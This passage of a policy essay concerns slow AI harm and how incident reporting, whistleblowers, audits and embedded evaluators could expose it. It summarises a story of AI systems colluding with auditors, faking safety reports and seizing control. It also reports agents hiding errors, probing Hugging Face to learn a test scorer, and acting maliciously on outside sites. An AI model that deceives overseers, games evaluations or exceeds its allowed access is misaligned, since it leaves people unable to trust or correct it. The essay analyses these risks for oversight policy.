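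Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines a society that takes the problem seriously. AI runs factories, investment and defence, and people judge it by results because they can no longer follow its reasoning. They discover the early failures, such as a factory colluding with its auditors to report good results, and drones in a war game surrendering a city while making it look safe. They respond by penalising results that later prove false, adding cameras and auditing the auditors. These corrections work for years. Eventually AI systems build and run the cameras too, people hear so many warnings that they cannot tell which are true, and every report still looks fine when the AI systems seize control.

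Christiano expected a better outcome than the one in this story, which he did not offer as a forecast. But he told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people cannot undo the change once they have delegated their work to a collective system much more powerful than they are.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the middle stage of such a story would not last. He argued that people will use AI to reverse the manipulation if it still mostly does what they want, and that otherwise they will soon lose control of military force as well. Christiano agreed that a takeover could follow within about a year, but thought people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe. If Shulman is right, the harm would not stay slow for long, and people would have little time to act on a warning.

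The history of hunger statistics suggests another objection. An AI system that manages rations could discourage complaints, but that would not change the children's weights recorded in India's family health survey. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for things people cannot check by hand, such as the safety of an automated weapons factory.

A little evidence supports the basic mechanism. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six cases OpenAI disclosed in September included models hiding errors. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. But people discovered both the hidden errors and the attack, which they would not have done in the later stages of Christiano's story.

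### What do the rules require?

| Remedy | Who collects the evidence | Who can publish it | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting duties | the developer | the developer, or the authority, often only in summary | an event that meets a legal definition |
| Whistleblower protection | employees | usually the authority that receives the report | an employee's decision to speak |
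| Outside audits | auditors, using the developer's records | whoever the law or contract allows | a schedule, a new model or an incident |
| Embedded evaluators | outsiders working inside the company | whoever the terms of access allow | a problem that the evaluators notice |

Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. OpenAI signed a European Union code that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But the code sets no deadline for the kind of activity that OpenAI's agents carried out on a German wiki, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin,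 2026).

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the reporting process that OpenAI introduced in September. In October the company still would not commit to a deadline for telling governments about an incident, promising only to tell them immediately once it was confident that one had occurred. If a company has to report an incident only after concluding that it occurred, the company has a reason to delay that conclusion. In 1943 the Famine Code gave the governor of Bengal a similar reason not to declare a famine.

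Someone also has to check whether deadlines are met. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, processed only 27 percent of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The public knows this because the Australian National Audit Office, which is independent of Services Australia, examined the agency's records and published the result.

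Slow harm mostly falls outside the new incident rules. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk that an AI system would slightly shorten thousands of lives would not meet that definition.

Employees may notice a pattern of harm before anyone else, but the whistleblower protections in California's AI law mainly cover those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Other employees can use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but much slow harm is legal. Since August 2026, EU rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including, in some circumstances, those who go public.

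Embedded evaluators could look for slow harm without waiting for an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to accepting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord in September that includes outside auditors. But an evaluator who depends on a company's permission can lose access, much as FEWS NET lost its funding. A legal right to data would be safer, and the EU already gives approved researchers one for the largest online platforms and search engines.

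### Would outsiders find out anyway?

Victims, rivals, journalists and courts can expose what a developer hides. Outsiders uncovered much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher in Germany found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May. It also reports that the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered malicious activity on the software site RubyGems before OpenAI's employees realised that their AI was responsible. A newspaper's questions led Google to confirm its incidents, and a senator's request made the Australian emails public. In 2025 two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models and published the results.

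But outsiders cannot always tell whose AI they have found. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, saw unusual activity on several American government websites but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. Outsiders also cannot tell from the known cases how many others remain undiscovered.

Tobacco is a better guide to slow harm. In 1950 British and American researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by asking hospital patients about their habits, without help from cigarette companies. The companies disputed the link for decades, until lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents. Independent science and the courts both worked, but many smokers died in the meantime. The researchers could also rely on patients to know whether they smoked, whereas a family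 that loses its rations may not know that an AI system made the decision, and the developer may own the records that could show it.
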